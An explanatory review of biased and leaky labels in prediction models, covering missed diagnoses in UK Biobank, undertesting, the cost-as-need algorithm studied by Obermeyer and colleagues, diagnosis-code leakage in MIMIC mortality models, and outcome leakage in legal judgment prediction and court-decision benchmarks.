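Jeong and colleagues looked for diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anemia in 186,449 volunteers whose family doctors' records covered at least the year before they joined. For diabetes they used HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, with the usual diagnostic threshold of 48 mmol/mol. For chronic kidney disease they required two different blood markers to both show that the kidneys were filtering too slowly. For anemia they used hemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men.

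They defined a record broadly, counting any diagnosis that a family doctor or hospital had coded or that the volunteer reported on joining. For diabetes and anemia, a relevant prescription also counted. The table shows how many people had a blood value in the disease range, how many of them had no record, and what happened to those people afterwards. The last two rows cover only England and Wales.

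| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| No record of the condition | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of these, had a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Of these, had another test at their family doctor's | 93% | 97% | 85% |
| Had a record within a year of the first abnormal result there | 81% | 37% | 38% |

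Diabetes was added to people's records fairly quickly, but kidney disease and anemia were not. Nearly everyone had another test, so a lack of testing cannot be the main reason. Among people whose condition was never recorded, 70% of those with poor kidney function and 42% of those with anemia had at least one abnormal result from their own doctor's practice.

Even after a second abnormal result, at least 90 days after the first, only 36% of the kidney group and 24% of the anemia group had a diagnosis recorded within a year. The anemia figure is low partly because doctors who act promptly had already recorded the diagnosis by then, so the remaining patients were those with slower or more sceptical doctors.

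Some missing records are justified, because one blood test does not establish a diagnosis and a doctor may rightly decide that a borderline value needs no code. The anemia data partly fit this explanation. When hemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold, 23% of people had a record within five years, compared with 54% when it was at least 2 g/dL below. When UK Biobank retested some volunteers in 2012 and 2013, only 26% of those with unrecorded anemia were still in the disease range. The share for kidney disease was 70%, based on only 61 people.

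But only 54% of the most severe cases had a record after five years, which suggests that doctors were not leaving out only the trivial ones. Jeong and colleagues could not distinguish sound judgement from oversight, and both probably contributed.

The kidney figure, at least, is similar outside UK Biobank. Jeong and colleagues cite an audit of family doctors in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met the laboratory criteria for moderate or severe kidney disease had no code for it.

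### Who gets a test and who gets a record

If records were missing at random, a model trained on the remaining ones would still rank people correctly. Jeong and colleagues tested whether they were by predicting which people with test values in the disease range had a record, using only information such as age, sex and recent visits to the doctor. They sorted the people with diabetes-range blood sugar into ten equal groups by their predicted chance of having a record. In the lowest group, 20% had one, compared with 98% in the highest. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anemia.

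Some of this is a result of diagnosis. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those who had an HbA1c test in the previous year already had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of those who did not. Doctors test known diabetics regularly, so a recent test often means that the diagnosis came first. A model trained on existing records can use evidence of care, such as these tests, to recognise patients whose diabetes is already known, but this does not help find undiagnosed patients.

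Unequal testing can distort labels even when every positive result is recorded. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when developers label everyone without a test as healthy. Developers of models for sepsis and hospital infections often do this, because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. Chang and colleagues distinguish *disparate censorship*, a difference in testing rates between groups, from *undertesting*, where one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. A group with less disease may reasonably get fewer tests overall without being undertested.

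Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. Suppose doctors test mainly patients whose risk is above some threshold, and set a higher threshold for one group, so that group is undertested. If the groups are alike in every input and in how the inputs relate to the disease, the model ranks patients equally accurately in both. If one group is generally at higher risk, the result depends on which group is undertested. In simulations with ten inputs, undertesting the low-risk group made the groups' AUROCs differ by at most 0.01. When the high-risk group was undertested instead, the difference grew steadily, because that group contained most of the cases that doctors could miss.

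Harm can also arise when a disease causes different symptoms in two groups, as heart attacks may in women and men. If doctors decide whom to test by the symptoms typical of men, they will miss some women at high risk while testing others at low risk, and the labels will rank the women's risk incorrectly. The proofs assume that the inputs fully determine who is ill, which is rarely true in medicine, so they are more useful for identifying possible harm than for ruling it out.

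Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston hospital database, for 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This difference is disparate censorship, but it does not show that Black patients were undertested, because the researchers did not match patients by risk.

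Labels can miss patients who were never tested, whether the labels come from laboratory results or diagnosis codes. Diagnosis codes can also miss patients whose doctors did not act on a test result, which Jeong and colleagues found happened often with kidney disease and anemia.

Disadvantaged groups had fewer missing records for anemia, contrary to what one might expect. Among people with anemia but no record of it when they joined, 36% of the most deprived fifth had a record within five years, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth. The same was true of 44% of non-white participants and 30% of white participants. More severe anemia did not explain either gap. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are more common in non-white people, explained only 3 points of the 14-percentage-point gap between the ethnic groups.

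For diabetes, non-white participants were less likely to have a record within five years (75% against 82%), but after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues do not know why the groups differed or whether doctors recognised anemia earlier in some of them. Correcting the anemia labels on the assumption that doctors overlook deprived patients most would have made the labels less accurate.

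### What a model trained on records misses

The models did *case finding*, which means choosing which undiagnosed people to test. Every model used the same 627 inputs, drawn from demographic details, visits, prescriptions and codes in the year before the person joined. The inputs did not include the blood results. Most of the comparisons use gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

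The models differed mainly in the label they learned to predict. One learned to predict who already had a record of the disease, as a developer with only health records might do. Another learned to predict disease-range blood values among people without a record. A third learned to predict who had either a record or a disease-range value, and a fourth who would receive a record within the next five years. The researchers then applied each model to people who had no record and were not in its training data, and counted the cases among the 10% with the highest scores.

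| Label used in training | Diabetes cases per 1,000 tests | Kidney disease cases per 1,000 tests | Anemia cases per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (people chosen at random) | about 8 | about 4 | about 30 |
| Existing record | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Existing record or blood value | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Record within the next five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Blood value | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

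The model trained on existing records found 26% fewer cases of diabetes than the model trained on blood values, 23% fewer cases of kidney disease and 29% fewer cases of anemia. It was still at least twice as good as chance, so the records are useful.

Errors in the label explain only part of this gap. The model trained on existing records learned from everyone, including people with a long-standing diagnosis, while the model trained on blood values learned only from people without a record, the same group it had to search. A model trained on the label that combines records and blood values allows a fairer comparison, because it learned from the same people as the model trained on records alone. The model trained on records alone found 20% fewer cases of diabetes, 8% fewer of kidney disease and 15% fewer of anemia than the model trained on the combined label. The rest of the gap may have more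 to do with whom the model learned from.

Logistic regression gave similar results for diabetes and anemia, with 22% and 21% fewer cases. For kidney disease, it showed no gap at first, but a 17% gap appeared when the researchers removed the 512 inputs that described past codes. They suspect the model trained on blood values had too few examples to handle so many inputs, since only about 500 people in each training set had unrecorded kidney disease.

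The reason a record is missing matters a great deal for whether the extra cases are worth finding. It matters less for training, as Jeong and colleagues write, because the model learns from the record either way. If the extra cases were mostly borderline values that a sensible doctor would ignore, a model that missed them would do little harm. The results at stricter thresholds, which count only the clearer cases, are therefore some of the most useful in the study. The gap between the models grew at these thresholds. The model trained on records found 48% fewer cases of hemoglobin below 11 g/dL than the model trained on blood values, and 32% fewer cases of HbA1c of at least 53 mmol/mol.

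The gap also shrank, to between 8% and 13%, when the models used only demographic and administrative inputs, mostly because the model trained on blood values got worse. For diabetes, however, the model trained on records found slightly more cases with 67 inputs than with 627 (16.2 per 1,000 tests instead of 15.2), and logistic regression's yield rose from 14.3 to 17.6 with fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory predicts this result when extra inputs reveal more about who gets a label than about who is ill. The pattern was not consistent for the other two conditions.

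The choice of label also changed who was offered a test. The model trained on records found 12% of the men with unrecorded anemia, while the model trained on blood values found 23%. Among people under 55, the share rose from 25% to 43%. For kidney disease, the share found rose from 41% to 64% among people aged 65 or over but fell from 12% to 4% among those under 55.

The most striking change was in diabetes, where the model trained on records found 32% of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants and the model trained on blood values found 89%. Both models found 18% of the unrecorded cases among white participants, so the whole gap between them came from non-white participants. But the model trained on blood values reached 89% by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had a value in the diabetes range. Testing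 nearly every non-white patient would do much the same. The blood test may also explain part of the difference, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

All these results come from one group of volunteers, who are healthier and less deprived than the British population. They also cannot show how much treatment would help the people a better model found.

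### Testing against later diagnoses

Most developers have no independent blood tests, so they check their models against diagnoses that doctors record later. A newly recorded diagnosis may be an old illness that a doctor has only just noticed. Among people whose first record of diabetes came within a year of joining UK Biobank, 48% already had a blood value in the diabetes range when they joined. Among people whose first record came two to five years after joining, the share was 13%.

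For anemia, changing the standard that the models were tested against almost reversed their ranking. The table gives the AUROC of the four gradient-boosting models against each standard.

| Label used in training | Against low hemoglobin on joining | Against an anemia record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Blood value | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Existing record or blood value | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Existing record | 0.655 | 0.642 |
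| Record within the next five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The model that was best at predicting later records was the worst at recognising existing anemia, and vice versa. A developer who wanted to find people with untreated anemia but could test models only against later diagnoses would have picked the wrong one. The reversal applies to ranking across the whole population. Among the 10% of people with the highest scores, the model trained on later records found slightly more cases than the one trained on existing records.

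Slow recording is only part of the explanation. Of the people whose first anemia record came two to five years after joining, 90% had normal hemoglobin when they joined. Most of them presumably became anemic later. Predicting this is useful, but it is a different task from finding people who are anemic now. The two tasks overlap more for diabetes. The models trained on blood values and on later records recognised existing diabetes almost equally well (0.680 and 0.677), so later diagnoses are a reasonable substitute for blood values in that case.

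### Two attempts at a correction

Jeong and colleagues also tried to repair the label by estimating the recording propensity. The earlier formula for a distorted label gives everyone's risk, but case finding concerns only people without a code, and this changes the calculation. In the earlier example, 60 of the 200 cases among 1,000 people like A had a code, which leaves 140 cases among 940 people without one, or 15%. Among 1,000 people like B, only 10 of the 910 without a code have the condition, or 1%. Person A's overall risk is only twice B's, but if neither has a code, A is about 14 times as likely to have the condition. If nobody gets a code by mistake, the chance that a person without a code has the condition is

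(η − p)/(1 − p),

where η is the real risk and p the probability of a code.

The distinction made a large difference. For anemia, logistic regression trained on records found 57 cases per 1,000 tests. Dividing its predictions by the estimated propensity raised this only to 59, but the formula for people without a code raised it to 74, about as many as a model trained directly on blood values found. The correction also helped find kidney disease.

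In other cases, the correction did worse than direct training. With gradient boosting, the corrected anemia model found 81 cases per 1,000 tests, while the directly trained model found 90. For diabetes, the correction did not clearly improve the gradient boosting model, and direct training did better with both methods.

The correction also needs the data it is meant to substitute for, because the researchers estimated the propensity from participants' blood tests. When they used tests from only 10% of the people in the training data, training directly on that small group worked as well as the correction for predicting diabetes and kidney disease, and better for anemia. A developer who has some independent measurements may as well train on them directly.

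In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to correct diagnostic bias without independent measurements. They also used UK Biobank to study chronic kidney disease, but worked from diagnoses and from urine tests that doctors had ordered. Their idea is that the stage of a disease at diagnosis can indicate how long the diagnosis was delayed. If one group's disease is usually at a late stage when doctors find it, doctors have probably been testing that group too rarely.

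The method uses a *hidden Markov model*, which treats each person as healthy, in an early stage of illness or in a late stage during every six-month period. People can only move forwards, and their true stage stays hidden until a test reveals it. A computer searches for the rates of illness, progression and testing that make the observed tests and diagnoses most likely. The researchers then estimate how many more people would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group. They add these missing diagnoses to the data at random, according to each person's estimated probability, and train an ordinary prediction model on the result.

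Among 123,460 people, diabetes raised the odds of a urine test in any six-month period about tenfold, a much larger effect than that of sex, ethnicity or deprivation. The method estimated that after five years doctors had diagnosed 58% of all people with kidney disease, but 80% of those who also had diabetes. An ordinary model underestimated the risk for people without diabetes. The corrected data contained 1.55 diagnoses for every one it predicted, compared with 1.01 for the model trained on the corrected data. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the ordinary model left the ratio at 1.55, because diabetes was the main influence on testing.

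The close match of 1.01 does not establish that the people given added diagnoses were ill, because Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared the predictions with data that already contained the diagnoses their method had added. The paper is also inconsistent about the reference group. The text describes it as people with diabetes, and the results fit that description, but the printed formula sets the effect of diabetes to zero, which would mean people without it.

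Simulations are a better test because the truth is known. When all the assumptions held, the correction reduced the ratio for the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to about 1. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio fell only to 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the corrected model overestimated that group's risk, with a ratio of 0.90.

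The blood tests that Jeong and colleagues used also cast doubt on one of the method's estimates. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimate that doctors detect 58% of undiagnosed late-stage cases every six months, which would be about 83% within a year. Jeong and colleagues' threshold for kidney disease roughly matches this stage, but only 37% of their unrecorded cases had a record within a year of an abnormal result at the doctor's. Their group has unusually many cases that were slow to be diagnosed, because it excludes everyone diagnosed before joining. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that more late-stage disease goes unrecorded than the method allows for, in which case the corrected data still contain too few diagnoses.

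### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a misleading proxy label comes from software that predicts patients' costs, which American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and specially trained nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

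The software read a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted the total cost of care in the next. Its developers did not give it the patient's race. Predicting cost seemed reasonable, because sick people generally cost more, insurers already had the figures, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and health. The software was fair as a forecast of cost, since Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

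Both results can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treated Black patients all reduced the care they received. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore have underestimated their need.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label would not have achieved the 46.5% that news reports often repeated, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance.

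The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training two new models with the same data and method, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the health model. But the health model's group accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might have preferred the model that predicted cost.

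The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label, because the researchers counted them from diagnosis codes. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, the count would have understated the difference in health. But other measurements support the main finding. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, higher blood sugar and worse kidney function.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from nearly 3.7 million people and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients. It then worked with the researchers, who were unpaid, on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84%. That result came from an experiment and does not establish that hospitals received the new version.

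The case has since become a standard test for methods for handling biased labels, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues base their health example on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity tool could identify the least biased of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) from a sample of only 1,024 patients, so a developer could check the choice of label before collecting a large dataset.

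Optum, the company behind the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement quoted in a news report on the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many things hospitals were meant to consider, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, but at the hospital in the study they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

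## Entries written after the outcome is known

Hospitals rarely make mistakes about whether a patient died, so death is a more reliable label than a diagnosis code. But a model trained to predict death can still fail if its inputs include entries that staff made after the dates recorded on them.

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MIMIC, a database of records from a Boston hospital. Staff took a patient's blood for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result reached the record 8 hours later. Software making a prediction at hour 44 could not have used it. But the database lists the result under the time of the sample, so a developer who collects everything dated before hour 44 will include it. In another hospital stay, the result for a sample of fluid from a patient's lungs came two months after the sample was taken.

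A late thyroid result probably does little harm to a model that predicts death, but a late entry is much more damaging when it reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. This problem is called *label leakage*, which means that a model's inputs reveal the outcome through information that would be unavailable when someone makes a real prediction. The model scores well on old records because it can use that information, but it loses this advantage on a case that is still open.

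Late entries can also get in when a developer selects the training data. Suppose a developer predicting sepsis uses septic patients' records only up to the start of the illness, but everyone else's records for the whole stay. Only patients without sepsis then have entries from the end of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes this as a common leak. The model can learn that people who come off a ventilator do not have sepsis, which does not help a doctor whose patient is still on one.

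### Diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay

A woman enters hospital with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, she goes into septic shock, and several days later her heart stops and she dies. Coders then read her notes and enter a code for each diagnosis. MIMIC records these codes for the whole stay, without individual times. If a developer uses them in a model meant to predict on the first day whether she will die, the model receives the codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest, although her doctors knew only about the pain at that point.

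Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, use a case like this to explain the problem, then test how well diagnosis codes alone predict death in hospital. They took 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death. They trained three common kinds of model on only the diagnosis codes from each stay, without ages, vital signs or laboratory results. On admissions they had not been trained on, the models reached an AUROC of 0.976 (logistic regression), 0.973 (XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting) and 0.971 (random forest, which averages many decision trees). Published models trained on the same hospital's data had scored lower, even though they used far more of the record.

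This is because the models were largely recognising deaths that had already happened or that staff expected. Among the most influential codes in the logistic regression, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The largest figure, 390, was for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 29 to 5,284. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. A code for brain death records the outcome itself, while the palliative care and do-not-resuscitate codes often mean that doctors already expected the patient to die.

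An odd code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, was also among XGBoost's 20 most important. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors document a scratched eye only when the patient has no more serious problem, so the code may signal a stable patient. This is a guess, because the importance score doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

To find out how common the practice is, the researchers searched for prediction studies based on the two latest versions of MIMIC. They went through the results in order of citations per year until they had 100 studies. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during a patient's hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that same stay as inputs. The documentation for both versions warns against this.

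The 40% figure is for well-cited MIMIC studies, and the share may be higher or lower for models built on private hospital data. The results of the studies that used the codes are not necessarily worthless. A diabetes code usually describes something doctors knew on the first day, and a model that used only such codes might perform almost as well without them. Ramadan and colleagues counted the studies that used the codes but did not measure how much the codes improved each study's results.

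### What the leak costs in use

Yang and colleagues measured the gain by training the same kind of model with and without hindsight. They used 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who stayed at least 72 hours, of whom 3.2% died by the day after discharge. The model was a logistic regression on counts of the codes in a patient's record, including codes for tests and drugs.

One version could use a dated entry only if the event had happened and the entry had become available before the prediction. For the other version, the researchers treated every diagnosis from the stay as known at admission, as happens when a developer attaches a table of diagnosis codes to the admission date. They then tested the second version twice, once on records backdated in this way and once on records that followed the first rule. The table gives the AUROC.

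| Time of prediction | Honest training and test | Backdated training and test | Backdated training, honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours after admission | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 hours | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 hours | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 hours | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

A developer who tested the two versions on old records, each under its own rule, would choose the backdated one, which scored 0.965 against 0.829. But when the backdated version is given only the information a hospital has after six hours, it scores 0.642. Leakage therefore inflates a model's test score and also makes the model worse in use. The backdated version had presumably learned to depend on codes that do not exist on the first day and to neglect the weaker signs available then, which makes it much worse than a model that never saw the late codes.

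Late laboratory results did far less damage than diagnosis codes, which accounted for almost all of it. When Yang and colleagues filtered entries by when the event happened instead of when the entry became available, the resulting model scored within 0.012 of one trained only on entries available at the time, with both tested on records restricted in the same way. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a model that forecasts the course of intensive care, reports a similarly small effect for clinical notes. About 10% of the notes were dated earlier than they were created, but moving every note to the time when staff first filed it changed a simple comparison model's average AUROC by only 0.001. That model used the type of each note but not its text, so the result does not rule out a problem with the text of late notes.

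Entries other than diagnosis codes can also leak the outcome. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) predicted death among patients who had been in intensive care for 48 hours. They left out diagnosis codes because the codes have no times, but then discovered that an earlier version of their model had used the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. The corrected model still predicted death well without it, reaching an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.900 on MIMIC-IV from vital signs, laboratory results, age and sex. They changed other parts of the model too, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the leak had contributed to the earlier score.

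### Facts written by a court that has already decided

Court records have the same problem in their text. A judge writes the whole judgment, including the section on the facts, after deciding the case. If an employment tribunal believed a worker's account of a disputed meeting, the judgment may present her account as fact. A model that predicts the winner from this section is using the tribunal's findings, which no lawyer had before the hearing.

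Researchers use judgments because courts publish them but seldom release claim forms, written responses or evidence. Some fields are filled in when a case begins, such as the nature-of-suit code that an American lawyer marks when filing, but a single number gives little information about the dispute.

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that the review found only 12, or 7%, that did so. Many of the others gave a model the text of the final judgment and asked it for the verdict, which the text contained. The few models that did predict decisions were much less accurate. The accuracy figures in the other 159 papers don't show how well a model would advise someone deciding whether to sue. Those papers may still be good research,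 since software that extracts the result from a judgment can be useful.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model gains from such hindsight. They used 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Most judgments decide several claims, so they separately predicted whether each of the 33,158 claims was a win for the worker, a loss, or "other", which covers outcomes such as a postponed decision.

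For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a roughly 80-word summary of the facts, rather than the judgment itself. A language model had written the description and the summary from the judgment, under instructions to keep the outcome out of the summary. The language model DeepSeek also used the judgments to label the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims.

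The best models were simple ones, with an F1 of about 62 averaged over the three outcomes. DeepSeek scored 54 when given five solved examples and 47 when given none. Two doctoral students who specialise in employment law scored about 51 working from the same short texts.

The models that beat the specialists had an advantage, because they had learned from 32,030 claims with known outcomes how often each kind succeeds, and the specialists had not. Some of the texts also revealed the outcome. At least one specialist thought this had happened in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%), despite the instructions to the language model. Nearly all the standard models did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that looked only at single words and so could not use a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

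The researchers then examined a model that used 5,000 three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek to pick out 200 phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". They trained and tested the model with and without these phrases.

| Phrases the model could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 in training and testing | 62.27 |
| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in testing | 60.85 |
| Only the other 4,800 | 61.62 |
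| Only the 200 | 56.07 |

A model given only the 200 phrases beat the specialists, but one given none of them did almost as well as the original model. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaked information when it is available but can otherwise learn from legitimate information. They recommend checking judgments for leaks instead of abandoning them as training data.

The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One of the listed phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim over unpaid wages. If such claims often succeed, the phrase is a fair clue that a lawyer would have from the start, and part of the score of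 56 came from legitimate prediction.

The list probably also misses some leaks. Deleting phrases cannot restore the evidence that the tribunal left out of its account, or turn its findings back into allegations. The loss of 0.65 points therefore reflects the removal of only one set of suspicious phrases, and removing all hindsight could cause a much larger loss.

### When the heading contains the answer

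Courts also publish databases of their decisions, with fields for the type of court, the form of the decision and the subject. Benchmark developers like these fields because they supply thousands of correct answers for free. A developer gives a model the text of a decision, asks what type of court issued it, and compares the reply with the field. But a decision of France's highest ordinary court begins with the words "Cour de cassation", so reading the first line is enough to answer.

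Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, tested how much of such a benchmark a program could solve without understanding law. He used decisions from the official registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. His program searched the first 1,500 characters for the name of a possible answer. If it found none, it gave the most common answer.

This search correctly told Dutch judgments from advisory opinions 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. It identified the type of French court 84% of the time, compared with 33% for a constant answer. It identified the form of Polish decisions 66% of the time, and none of the nine language models that Ovcharov tested beat it by more than about seven points.

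A model might not need the printed answer even when the text contains it. To check this, Ovcharov replaced the names of the possible answers with a blank marker throughout the text and asked the same models the same questions. The table covers the six tasks on which the search had beaten a constant answer. The first two columns of figures show the share the search got right, and the others show the change in the models' accuracy in percentage points.

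| Task | Search, original text | Search, names removed | Median change, nine models | Largest fall | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch form of decision | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | −47.5 | −0.1 |
| French type of court | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Polish form of decision | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | −11.6 | −0.8 |
| Czech form of decision | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | −26.0 | −4.2 |
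| Lithuanian type of case | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | −27.2 | +0.9 |
| French form of decision | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

With the names in place, all nine models scored between 99.4% and 100% on the Dutch task. Without them, Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, little better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models tested, hardly changed. The leak had hidden a difference of almost 48 points between the best and worst models, so someone choosing by the original scores would have thought them interchangeable.

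Answer format explains part of the drop. Once the names were removed, some models, especially Claude Haiku 4.5, replied with a paragraph more often, and Ovcharov scored only the first line. But on the Dutch task, Haiku lost 33 points even though it almost always gave single-word answers.

The remaining scores also reflect more than legal understanding. Every Dutch advisory opinion in the sample comes from the office of the Procurator General, an adviser to the supreme court, and Ovcharov left the office's name in the text. A model that has learned what the office does can answer from the name alone.

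Some of the leaks came from the registry rather than the court. Every Lithuanian document came with a header from the registry's website that gave the type of case and its subject. After Ovcharov removed the header, only 58 of 1,000 documents still contained the answer, and the search's accuracy on the type of case fell from 75% to 49%.

The French registry caused the opposite problem, because one of its categories was almost impossible for models to predict. It files some decisions under "autre" ("other"), and these made up 165 of the 787 documents in the task on the form of French decisions. Of the 165, 112 were in substance ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation, and the models usually labelled them that way. No model scored above 2.4% on the "autre" documents. Without them, accuracy on the task ranged from about 69% to 98%. The category made a fairly easy task look hard, and a model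 that learned to reproduce it would have learned the registry's filing habits.

Only one of Ovcharov's tasks resembles a forecast. The models read the facts section of a French decision, without the ruling, and chose among seven outcomes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right 44% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. Hindsight in the facts evidently did not make this easy. But 93% of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which rules on whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not re-examine the facts, so the facts are of little help in predicting its rulings. Models may not score as low on trial court decisions.

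### When it is legitimate to use late entries

Most of Ovcharov's tasks concern decisions that a court has already issued. Software that sorts them by type of court for an archive should read the heading, as a clerk would. Having the answer printed there is a problem only if someone treats a high score as evidence of legal skill.

The same entry can thus be a leak for one purpose and a proper input for another. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that developers need more than a simple rule against using information from the future, and should consider when a model makes its predictions and what they are for. If a hospital wants to predict on the day of discharge which patients are likely to return within a month, it can't use codes that its coders have not yet entered. It can probably use those codes if it runs the model two weeks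 later to plan follow-up calls.

Hospital statistics are another proper use of final codes. A health ministry that compares death rates has to allow for some hospitals admitting sicker patients, and it can use the final codes to do so because every stay in the comparison is over. But it has to leave some codes out. If it allowed for every cardiac arrest, a hospital whose poor care caused cardiac arrests would appear to have admitted sicker patients. *Short-term mortality after intensive care admission*, a study of leukemia patients, leaves codes for complications out of its main model for a related reason. The complications may be steps on the way to death rather than signs of how ill the patients were at the start.

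American hospitals mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission, which helps with this choice. But the mark doesn't make the codes safe for forecasting, because coders add it only after they have assigned the codes, as Ramadan and colleagues point out. It shows that the patient arrived with the disease, not that anyone knew about it yet. Coders would mark appendicitis as "present on admission" for the woman with abdominal pain, even if doctors took two days to find it.

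### Ways to remove the leak

Ramadan and colleagues recommend that developers fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only what the record system had stored by then. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this rule lowered the six-hour AUROC from 0.965 to 0.829. The higher figure was never achievable in a hospital, because it relied on information stored after the moment of prediction. When the test records contained only information stored by that moment, the rule raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.829.

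Many databases don't record when every entry became available. Yang and colleagues had to assume that 11% of timed entries in MIMIC-IV, 51% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins and almost 100% in one from the University of Colorado became available at the time of the event. A developer with data like Colorado's can apply the rule and still include late entries.

Diagnosis codes from earlier stays are a partial substitute. They cover long-term conditions such as diabetes, though the developer must check that nobody revised them later in a dispute over payment. They don't help with a patient's first visit or a new illness.

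Free text needs more care because, as *From Sentiment to Signal* points out, a doctor's note about comfort care or a family meeting usually follows a decision to stop treatment. A model that picks up such language is therefore detecting a consequence of the expected death. The article recommends checking when each note was written and repeating the analysis twice, once without the last 24 hours of every stay and once without the last 48. It acknowledges that this method is blunt, because the final hours of patients who die may also contain warning signs that a useful model should detect.

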